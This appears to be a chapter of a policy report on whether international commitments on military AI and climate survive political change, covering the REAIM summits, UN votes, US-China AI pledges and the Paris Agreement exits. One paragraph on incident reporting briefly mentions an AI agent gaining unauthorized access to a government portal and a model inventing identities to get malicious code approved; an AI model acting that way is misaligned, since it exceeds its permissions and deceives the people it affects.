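The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the three held so far.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
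| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China changed its position between the first two summits even though its leader stayed the same, so sudden reversals can also happen in countries without competitive elections.

At A Coruña, Li Chijiang, an arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role. Neither point obviously conflicts with the document China declined to endorse. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin argued that China feared rules that would lock in Western advantages,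 that the United States wanted to protect its lead and keep its military options open, and that both saw limited value in a declaration without binding force. This is one journalist's interpretation, and a reporter for a party newspaper has reason to portray American motives unfavorably.

The A Coruña text asks for more than its predecessors did, at least on paper. Spain, the host, wanted to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Summit 2026*. The resulting document, published by REAIM (2026), invites governments to take steps that an outsider could look for:

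- training and familiarizing personnel with a system before they use it in operations
- keeping audit trails and a way of reporting incidents
- building testing requirements into procurement, with certification where appropriate
- appointing a national official for responsible military AI
- sharing their methods of legal review and risk assessment with other countries

Much of the wording is still soft, and the document gives endorsers more paperwork but sets no new limit on what their weapons may do. Governments should "consider" risk assessments and crisis-communication arrangements, and explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". The 2026 text does not mention nuclear weapons, whereas the Seoul blueprint stressed human control over decisions to use them. An expert commission set up under REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on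 that subject, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, but RSIS notes that the document includes none of the three.

### Why fewer countries signed at A Coruña

By the end of the A Coruña summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the declaration. "Several attendees and delegates" told Reuters that this was partly due to strained relations between the United States and its European allies, and that uncertainty about those relations in the coming months and years had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

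The statement deserves attention because attendees seldom say openly that doubts about the United States affect what other governments will promise. But it is weak evidence, because the report identifies neither the speakers nor the hesitant countries, and the speakers may have been guessing at other delegations' motives. A hesitant country may also have signed in the end. According to RSIS, Europeans had been worrying in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland, which does make the claim plausible.

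The United States also made no promise at A Coruña, so the hesitation was not strictly a discounting of American promises. Two motives would fit the report. A government that doubts American commitments to protect it might want to keep its own military options open. Another might be responding to American power, avoiding a document that Washington had rejected for fear of making a quarrel worse.

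The later list of endorsers limits how much either motive can explain. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries, including 24 of NATO's 32 members. Among those 24 are Britain, France, Germany and Denmark, which had the most to fear over Greenland. Apart from the United States, the missing NATO members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Even if transatlantic doubts kept all seven away, their absence would account for less than half of the fall from Seoul's total.

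Poland and the three Baltic states had another reason for caution. They border Russia and may want autonomous weapons to defend themselves. All four had abstained on a UN resolution about such weapons in December 2024, according to a list from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The United States, then still under Biden, did not abstain.

Other explanations for the fall are at least as well supported. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Waldersee on the record that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, and the text had become more concrete. Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. That problem would exist whoever was president,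 although the absence of both major powers made it worse.

RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned and that governments had lost momentum by then. Some observers blame competition from the UN, where a parallel discussion of military AI began in 2024. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. That answers the claim that the organizers were rivals, but a busy foreign ministry could still have decided that one process was enough.

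The closing figure also overstated the fall. Forty states had endorsed the document by late February, and the official list later reached 45, still about a quarter below Seoul's total. American unpredictability may have contributed to the decline, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause.

### American votes at the United Nations

UN votes are a second measure of change, and they require less guesswork about motives because almost every country votes on a similar text each year. Every year since 2023, the General Assembly has adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

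| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |

The first row comes from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The other totals come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In 2025 the United States voted no, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

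The resolutions changed somewhat. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report on governments' views, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). In 2024 it added two days of informal consultations, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). In 2025 it urged the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but ordered no more consultations. Stop Killer Robots called this "a modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

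The mention of negotiations could explain part of the American switch, although the resolution did not start any. The United States also voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar text in 2025, which is better evidence of a reversal. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation as warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", although the resolution's main practical step was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva. The American objection closely resembles the one Kratsios later made in New Delhi and is the best available clue to why the United States refused to sign at A Coruña.

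In 2025 the United States also opposed a new resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. But Britain and France voted against it too, so the American vote is weak evidence that the change of administration affected policy.

The United States has also hardened its votes on subjects unrelated to AI. It abstained in 2024 on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East and voted against it in 2025. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which 178 countries supported, according to a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Governments had adopted that resolution without a vote in each of the previous four years. A partner should therefore read the AI votes partly as a rejection of UN processes in general.

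Few countries followed the American change on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine had abstained in 2024, but none abstained or voted against the resolution in 2025. Support in committee then rose from 156 states to 163 in 2026, going by the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show how the United States voted in 2026, but it took a clear position in that autumn's talks in Geneva.

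### The Geneva talks of 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On the last day of a negotiating session in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising a draft on these weapons. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) attributes this account to the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting.

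On November 4 the United States proposed five more years of expert work toward a nonbinding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The United States argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments can adopt nonbinding rules faster than a treaty and update them as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it.

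The UN talks on AI weapons ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

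The American preference for nonbinding rules has lasted through a change of president, which makes it one of the more predictable parts of the country's policy. There is some case for flexibility because weapons technology is moving faster than treaty negotiations, but rules that are easy to update are also easy for the next president to drop. The 2023 declaration was nonbinding, and its endorsers still do not know whether the United States stands by it.

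## American and Chinese undertakings on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have also made promises about AI directly to each other. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and their presidents reached understandings on it three times between November 2024 and November 2026. None of these understandings is a treaty, and either government could drop them without breaking international law. Biden made the first presidential promise and Trump made the later ones, which allows a test of whether one president's promise to a rival outlasted a change of party.

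### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Officials held one session in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They announced no agreement, and no second session followed before Biden left office.

The two presidents met again in Lima on November 16, 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The Democrats had lost the presidency eleven days earlier. Under the earlier model, a partner should give very little for a promise from a president with nine weeks left in office, and China gave only the same promise in return.

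Under Trump, American and Chinese officials discussed AI in trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported such discussions days before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23 to 25, 2026. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, and American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting brought "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

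Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump had said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. That objection evidently does not extend to bilateral understandings with China.

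### The American and Chinese accounts compared

Each government published its own account of these meetings. The American wording on the Washington summit comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

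| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva: complaints | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Stern objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima: nuclear weapons | Humans keep control over the decision to use them | The same |
| Lima: other military AI | Develop it prudently and responsibly | The same |
| Washington: the dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
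| Washington: next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Washington: the channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen: human control | Humans involved in any military decision; no autonomy for major military actions | AI should always remain under human control; no mention of military decisions |

The Washington texts are so close that negotiators must have settled most of the wording together. The main difference is the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI). The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The new term is probably just branding, but if a later American official took "SI incidents" to mean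 only accidents with the most powerful models, the channel would cover less than China expects.

The Shenzhen accounts differ in substance. Bessent's fullest statement, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, contains two standards. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and the second is only that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's defenses that fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would break the first standard but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

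Bessent's account is still plausible, because the Chinese readout is a summary and China's delegation had already called for human control of weapon systems at the REAIM summit in A Coruña. But the evidence for the Shenzhen pledge is an American official's television interview, whereas in Lima both governments published the same pledge. A Chinese official could later deny the details without contradicting the readout.

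### What the two governments have set up since

By early December 2026 the dialogue had a name and a purpose, but the incident channel was still mostly a plan. In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development.

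Bessent said Washington and Beijing were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They also do not appear to have published an account of a separate dialogue session in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

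The lack of an agreed threshold for reporting AI incidents matters more than the lack of a telephone number to call. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Neither case obviously threatened China, and it isn't clear whether the United States would have had to report either one. Governments also have reasons not to report, because an alert would reveal to a rival what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it. Unless the two sides agree in advance on what to report, each can honestly decide that its own accidents don't need to be reported.

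By September, the two militaries had also not finished a separate agreement on crisis communication. China's Foreign Ministry said the armed forces would conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible". The delay affects AI because the two sides would probably use that military link first if an AI system fired by mistake.

### Did Biden's pledge on nuclear weapons survive?

Trump does not appear to have renounced or formally reaffirmed the Lima pledge. The Shenzhen understanding is similar but broader, since most military decisions do not involve nuclear weapons. But Bessent presented the understanding as an achievement of Trump's trip, and the Chinese readout does not mention Lima. The idea survived a change of party, but in a new agreement rather than a renewal of the old one.

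In 2025 the United States, Britain and France voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. All three had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, so they were rejecting a UN text on a subject where their own policy already required human control. The American vote is therefore not clear evidence that the United States had abandoned that policy.

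The pledge was cheap to keep. The Pentagon had said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a human would stay involved in every action critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Biden was therefore promising China something the United States already meant to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff *T* is larger than the reward *R*. Here it is probably smaller, because letting software launch a nuclear war would be dangerous for the country that did it, whatever its rival did. When *T* is below *R* but still above *P*, the right side of the condition for cooperation is negative:

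*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The left side can never be negative, so the promise holds whatever the reversal risk *q*. A partner does not need to trust the next president to keep it, because any president would want to.

The pledge also served both leaders' own interests, since no president or party leader gains from handing a nuclear decision to a machine. Congress supported the principle too, stating in the annual defense law of December 2024 that the use of AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. Trump could accept the principle without adopting anything his voters associated with Biden's AI policy.

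The lack of verification made the pledge even easier to keep in place. There were no inspectors to expel and no budget to cut, so a government that changed its mind could quietly change its software instead of openly leaving. Outsiders therefore learn less from the pledge's survival, because they can see that neither government has repudiated it but not whether the two command systems comply.

The Geneva dialogue also required little of either government, but it lapsed. Unlike a promise not to do something, which can survive neglect, a dialogue ends as soon as officials stop scheduling meetings. The two governments did not announce another one until 28 months after Geneva, with a new name and mostly different departments in charge on the American side. The incident channel resembles the dialogue more than the pledge, since someone has to be available to answer it at any hour.

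The Shenzhen understanding may be a better test than Lima if it covers conventional forces. Letting drones or missile defenses act without human approval could give one side a speed advantage, so *T* may well exceed *R* here. The word "major" would give both militaries a way around the promise. It is not yet known whether either government will hold back a useful weapon because of it.

### How Chinese officials describe American reliability

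According to the Chinese account of the Lima meeting, where both sides made the nuclear pledge, Xi told Biden that words had to match actions, that China kept its word, and that the United States would harm its own image and mutual trust if it always said one thing and did another. Biden had said several times that he did not support Taiwanese independence or seek a new cold war, and Chinese officials usually contrasted those assurances with arms sales to Taiwan and export controls on technology.

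The complaint continued under Trump. In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi warned that no country should imagine it could suppress China and keep good relations with it. That October the Commerce Ministry objected that the United States had imposed a series of new restrictions within about twenty days of trade talks in Madrid. Both complaints concern what an administration does while in office, so neither depends on an election. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so Chinese officials could easily have made the same objection again.

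Chinese officials' public language was warmer in late 2026. After the Washington summit, Wang called the two leaders' exchanges "the most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He counted three meetings and five telephone calls since Trump's return. But he also set out what China expected in return, including that neither country should seek "unilateral absolute advantage", which is hard to reconcile with an American policy of staying ahead in AI. In Shenzhen, Xi said that sustaining the momentum depended on carrying out what the two leaders had agreed.

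Commentators in the state press attach similar conditions. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang 2026, Global Times), Chinese observers predict further cooperation provided that both countries uphold equality, respect and mutual benefit. Such statements are a poor guide to private judgments, since officials had every reason to call Xi's visit a success and, in 2024, to put pressure on a departing president. The recurring demand that words match deeds is better evidence of those judgments, because Chinese leaders made it to both administrations.

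Chinese officials have also doubted American motives on AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and for cooperation between the two countries. Chinese leaders and state media initially dismissed this as fearmongering meant to benefit the United States. Trump called the same fears a "sick conspiracy" meant to benefit China. Each government suspected that restraint would benefit the other, which suggests that both would doubt even a sincere offer.

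### American doubts about China

American officials worry more that China's present leader will secretly break a promise than that a new leader will reverse it. China's main credibility problem is cheating, while the United States' is reversal. A change in American policy usually becomes public through a published order, a lawsuit or a leak. China has no independent courts, opposition party or free press to expose a breach, and it publishes very little about its nuclear forces or its military's use of AI.

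American skeptics most often cite the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun before the agreement. Trump's first administration renewed the understanding with China in October 2017. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the limits of the agreement. China denied this.

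The hacking agreement only partly supports American doubts. It lasted into the term of a president from the other party, and relations had deteriorated into a trade war by the time Joyce made the accusation. China may have cheated throughout, or it may have stopped cooperating when it thought the wider bargain was over. It is hard to tell which without agreed verification.

Compliance was easier to measure under the trade agreement that Trump signed with China in January 2020. China promised to buy large additional amounts of American goods and services over two years. It bought less than 60 percent of the promised total, according to calculations by the economist Chad Bown. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. Customs records showed the gap within months, but no comparable public record exists for software inside a military command system.

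Americans also have reason to doubt that China would answer a call in a crisis. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled several military talks. In February 2023 its defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva session, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. China tends to treat communication as a reward for good behavior, so it might close a channel during the kind of crisis the two governments built it to handle.

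In New York, Bessent acknowledged the limits of cooperation, saying, "Our interests will not always coincide". In the planned exchange on testing methods, each side might share only what it has already published, because explaining how to test a model for dangerous abilities can also reveal what those abilities are.

### Personal diplomacy and standing institutions

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who also leads the trade talks, is the public face of the new dialogue and said it began at Trump's direction. The dialogue therefore has the president's attention, which matters in dealing with China, where officials rarely act without approval from the top. Even the Geneva session required an agreement between the two countries' leaders. A purely technical committee might have met regularly without the authority to discuss anything of substance.

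But dependence on two leaders makes the dialogue more fragile. Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next president will not inherit their friendship in January 2029. In McGillivray and Smith's model, punishment aimed at an individual leader ends when that leader leaves office, and goodwill aimed at an individual leader ends the same way. The link to trade is a more immediate danger, because a quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw the new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the détente.

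Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September agreements as an attempt to address this weakness. He told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy was important, but that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Little of this is in place so far. The channel has no known staff, and the military memorandum had not been concluded when he spoke.

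The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more solid institution. The United States and the Soviet Union created it in June 1963 with a signed memorandum and a technical annex that specified the equipment and routes. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each side knew the other was still there. Both countries had new leaders by the time they first used it in a crisis, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hotline required only that operators on each side follow a routine, even if the two countries did not trust each other.

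An AI channel has a harder job, since the first people to notice an accident will often work for a private company. But similar signs would show whether it is working:

- Both governments name an office that staffs the channel at all hours, and tell their AI developers how to reach it.
- They agree on written thresholds, with examples of incidents that each side must report.
- They test the line on a schedule, and include exercises with a simulated incident.
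- One side reports an embarrassing accident of its own before the press does.
- The channel stays open through a serious dispute over Taiwan or chips.
- Officials under a different American president hold the next session on time.

Outsiders could check the first and last of these fairly easily. A successful alert might stay secret for years, and if nobody uses the channel, outsiders can't tell whether there were no incidents or both governments hid them. The regular tests are therefore the most useful thing for the two governments to publish, because publishing them would reveal nothing about either side's models.

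## The two American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement

The first American promises on frontier AI date only from 2023, so partners have had little time to react to their reversal. Climate policy has a longer record. The United States has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, and each time it left, nearly 200 other governments had to decide how much effort to make without American participation.

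### From Kyoto to Paris

Before the Paris Agreement, the United States signed but never joined the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave developed countries binding targets for cutting emissions. Before governments adopted the protocol, the Senate made clear that it would not approve it. The Clinton administration signed in 1998 without asking for the Senate's consent, and in 2001 George W. Bush's administration announced that it would not implement the protocol.

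Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, describe how the American absence from the Kyoto Protocol affected other countries. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from developed countries that together produced 55 percent of developed-country emissions. Without the United States, its supporters had to win over Russia, which obtained concessions on how the protocol would work and the EU's support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force in 2005. Australia cited the American absence as one of its main arguments for staying out, and Canada left in 2011, partly because the United States was not a party. The remaining members mostly met their original targets, but none raised its target to make up for the United States.

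Negotiators designed the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join it without the Senate. Each party sets its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and updates it every five years. Parties are legally required to submit pledges but not to meet them, and the compliance body cannot punish anyone. Barack Obama could therefore join by executive action over the objections of Republican senators. Pickering and his co-authors pointed out in 2017 that a later president could leave or return just as easily.

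### How Article 28 slowed the first exit

Under Article 28 of the agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force for that party, and it remains a member for a year after giving notice.

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| In force for the United States from | November 4, 2016 | February 19, 2021 |
| Trump announces or orders the exit | June 1, 2017 | January 20, 2025 |
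| Earliest possible notice | November 4, 2019 | February 19, 2024 |
| Actual notice | November 4, 2019 | January 27, 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | November 4, 2020 | January 27, 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 41 months | 12 months |
| Presidential election in between | Yes, one day before the exit | No |

The effective dates of the first withdrawal and the return come from 21st Century Chronicle, a news site. The effective date of the second withdrawal comes from the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notice to the other parties.

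The long delay reduced the impact of the first withdrawal. Other governments knew from the start that the United States would hold a presidential election before it took effect, so they could wait before changing their own plans. Joe Biden won that election and rejoined the agreement after the United States had been outside it for only 107 days.

But the delay protected only American membership. Trump had ordered the repeal of Obama's main climate rules in March 2017, before announcing the exit, and the agreement did not require the United States to meet its target. The commitment had therefore lost much of its practical effect more than three years before it legally ended. The delay also kept a government that opposed the agreement in the talks on the agreement's detailed rules. Pickering and colleagues cite the researcher Luke Kemp, who argued that the other parties might be better off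 if the United States left than if it stayed and obstructed them. Pickering and colleagues found some evidence against the fear of obstruction at the 2017 talks, where American career diplomats seemed willing to be constructive.

The second exit was faster because the three-year bar on withdrawal had already expired. It began in February 2021, when the United States rejoined, and ended under Biden, who did not want to leave. In 2016 the agreement had entered into force four days before the election, so nearly all of the three years fell within Trump's first term. Such a clause restrains a successor most when a treaty takes effect late in a presidential term. In the earlier model, by contrast, a promise made late in a term was worth less because an election was near. Trump's 2025 order also declared that the United States would consider its obligations over as soon as it gave notice, regardless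 of Article 28.

Trump's January 2026 memorandum on leaving the UNFCCC went further, covering 66 international organizations and treaties, including the UN's scientific panel on climate change, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). Just Security noted that the memorandum described withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, which left open whether a formal exit would follow. The administration settled the question by giving notice of withdrawal on February 27, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

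Only members of the UNFCCC can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president could not rejoin the agreement without also rejoining the UNFCCC. In the meantime, the United States will lose its seats on the boards of the convention's climate funds and any say over the American money already in them, as Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council notes in Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*.

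### What other governments said

Kenny (2023) recalls in *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement* that Trump's first withdrawal announcement prompted fears that other states would follow and the agreement would collapse. Instead, the rest of the G7 reaffirmed the agreement at once, the EU and China issued a joint statement supporting it, and India recommitted to its target, according to Brookings' *The galvanized world response to Trump's Paris Agreement decision*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to go "above and beyond" the agreement. At the G20 summit that July, the leaders of the 19 other members called it "irreversible".

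A few governments wavered. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were reportedly reconsidering their commitment but joined the G20 statement. Turkey openly suggested it might not ratify, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan cited the cut in American climate finance as a key reason. It ratified in 2021 and hosted the annual UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026.

The response to the second exit was similar. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe would "stay the course", and China called itself "a doer" (Nie, 2025, *Cold Feet on Climate Change?*). The magazine *Resources* reported in 2025 that some people involved in clean energy in India worried about losing capital for projects such as green hydrogen. It also reported more open doubts elsewhere. Indonesia's climate envoy said it was unfair to expect his country to act if the United States would not, Argentine President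 Javier Milei said he wanted to leave the agreement, and a party in New Zealand's governing coalition raised the possibility of leaving.

No other country has formally left the agreement. In January 2026 the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that "all other nations are stepping forward together" (UN Climate Change, *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, 2026). Continued membership supports only part of that claim, because staying in the agreement requires little and a government can reaffirm it while doing less.

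### Whether their pledges changed

In June 2017 EU officials declined to raise the bloc's target to compensate for the United States. For the next three years there was little sign that other governments would do more to make up for reduced American effort. Two new commitments came before Biden took office. In September 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060, and that December the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40 percent cut in emissions to 55 percent.

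*The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, from the International Energy Agency, shows that the pledges countries submitted in 2016 implied growth in energy emissions of 0.6 percent a year, while the round around the 2021 Glasgow summit implied a fall of about 1 percent a year until 2030. Some of that improvement came from Biden's own pledge, and the falling price of renewable energy would have contributed under any president. Still, the first American withdrawal did not stop other countries from promising more.

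The round of pledges that followed Trump's return was later and weaker. Governments were supposed to submit their 2035 pledges by February 2025, a deadline later extended to September. About 20 had done so by the summer and only 60 (under a third of the parties) by the end of September, according to UN News (2025). By March 27, 2026, the total had passed 130 out of 194.

The American exit cannot explain most of the delay. The original deadline fell three weeks after Trump's order, so governments that missed it were probably already behind. In 2021 well over 100 countries submitted pledges before the Glasgow summit, most of them with time to spare, but the pandemic had postponed the summit by a year, which gave them longer to prepare.

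Under the new pledges, energy emissions would grow by 0.4 percent a year until 2035, or fall by 0.3 percent a year if countries also carry out the parts that depend on outside help. Either result is worse than under the Glasgow pledges. The IEA excluded the American pledges from its total because the United States had abandoned them, which accounts for some of the difference. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the withdrawal would directly add about 0.1°C of warming this century.

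Results have varied among the countries that stayed. The pledges of advanced economies imply cuts in energy emissions of 5.5 percent a year, the steepest of any group. The EU promised to cut emissions by 66 to 73 percent from 1990 levels by 2035, but only after a long internal dispute over its 2040 target. European leaders attributed the delay to industrial competitiveness and high energy prices. Resources judged that American unwillingness to act made it harder for Europeans to push for a strong target, and predicted that China would feel less pressure without an American pledge to match. In September 2025 China nevertheless announced its first target for an absolute cut, a small one of 7 to 10 percent from peak emissions by 2035.

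Even if fully met, current pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, far short of the 45 percent needed to return to 1.5°C of warming with the smallest possible overshoot, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Pledges had also fallen short before either American withdrawal. Because nobody can observe what governments would have pledged in 2025 had the United States still been in the agreement, some researchers have turned to simulations.

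### Money for developing countries

Climate finance is easier to measure, and the American contribution stopped more abruptly. Obama promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the UNFCCC's main fund for developing countries, and delivered $1 billion. Trump refused to pay the rest, which was about a fifth of the fund's initial budget. In his second term, he also withdrew the United States from a partnership that was helping South Africa close coal-fired power plants. South Africa lost money that an earlier American administration had promised and that it had already planned on.

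Developed countries agreed in 2009 to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 from public and private sources. They missed the deadline and reached the goal in 2022. The amount rose to a record $136.7 billion in 2024, according to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026). The system therefore recovered from the first American withdrawal, helped by the American return.

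The prospects for public climate finance have been much worse since the second exit. Most donors' multiyear pledges expired in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had announced new ones, with Britain the only major donor among them. As a result, promised public funding has fallen from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Biden had promised $11.4 billion a year, so the loss of the American pledge could account for at most about two-fifths of the fall.

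Germany, France and Japan have not said how much they will give. Experts told Gabbatiss that wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right were making new pledges harder. This tally counts a donor that has announced nothing as zero, even if it keeps paying, so spending may fall less than pledges. The figures are consistent with other donors using the American exit as an excuse to give less, but they do not show that this is happening.

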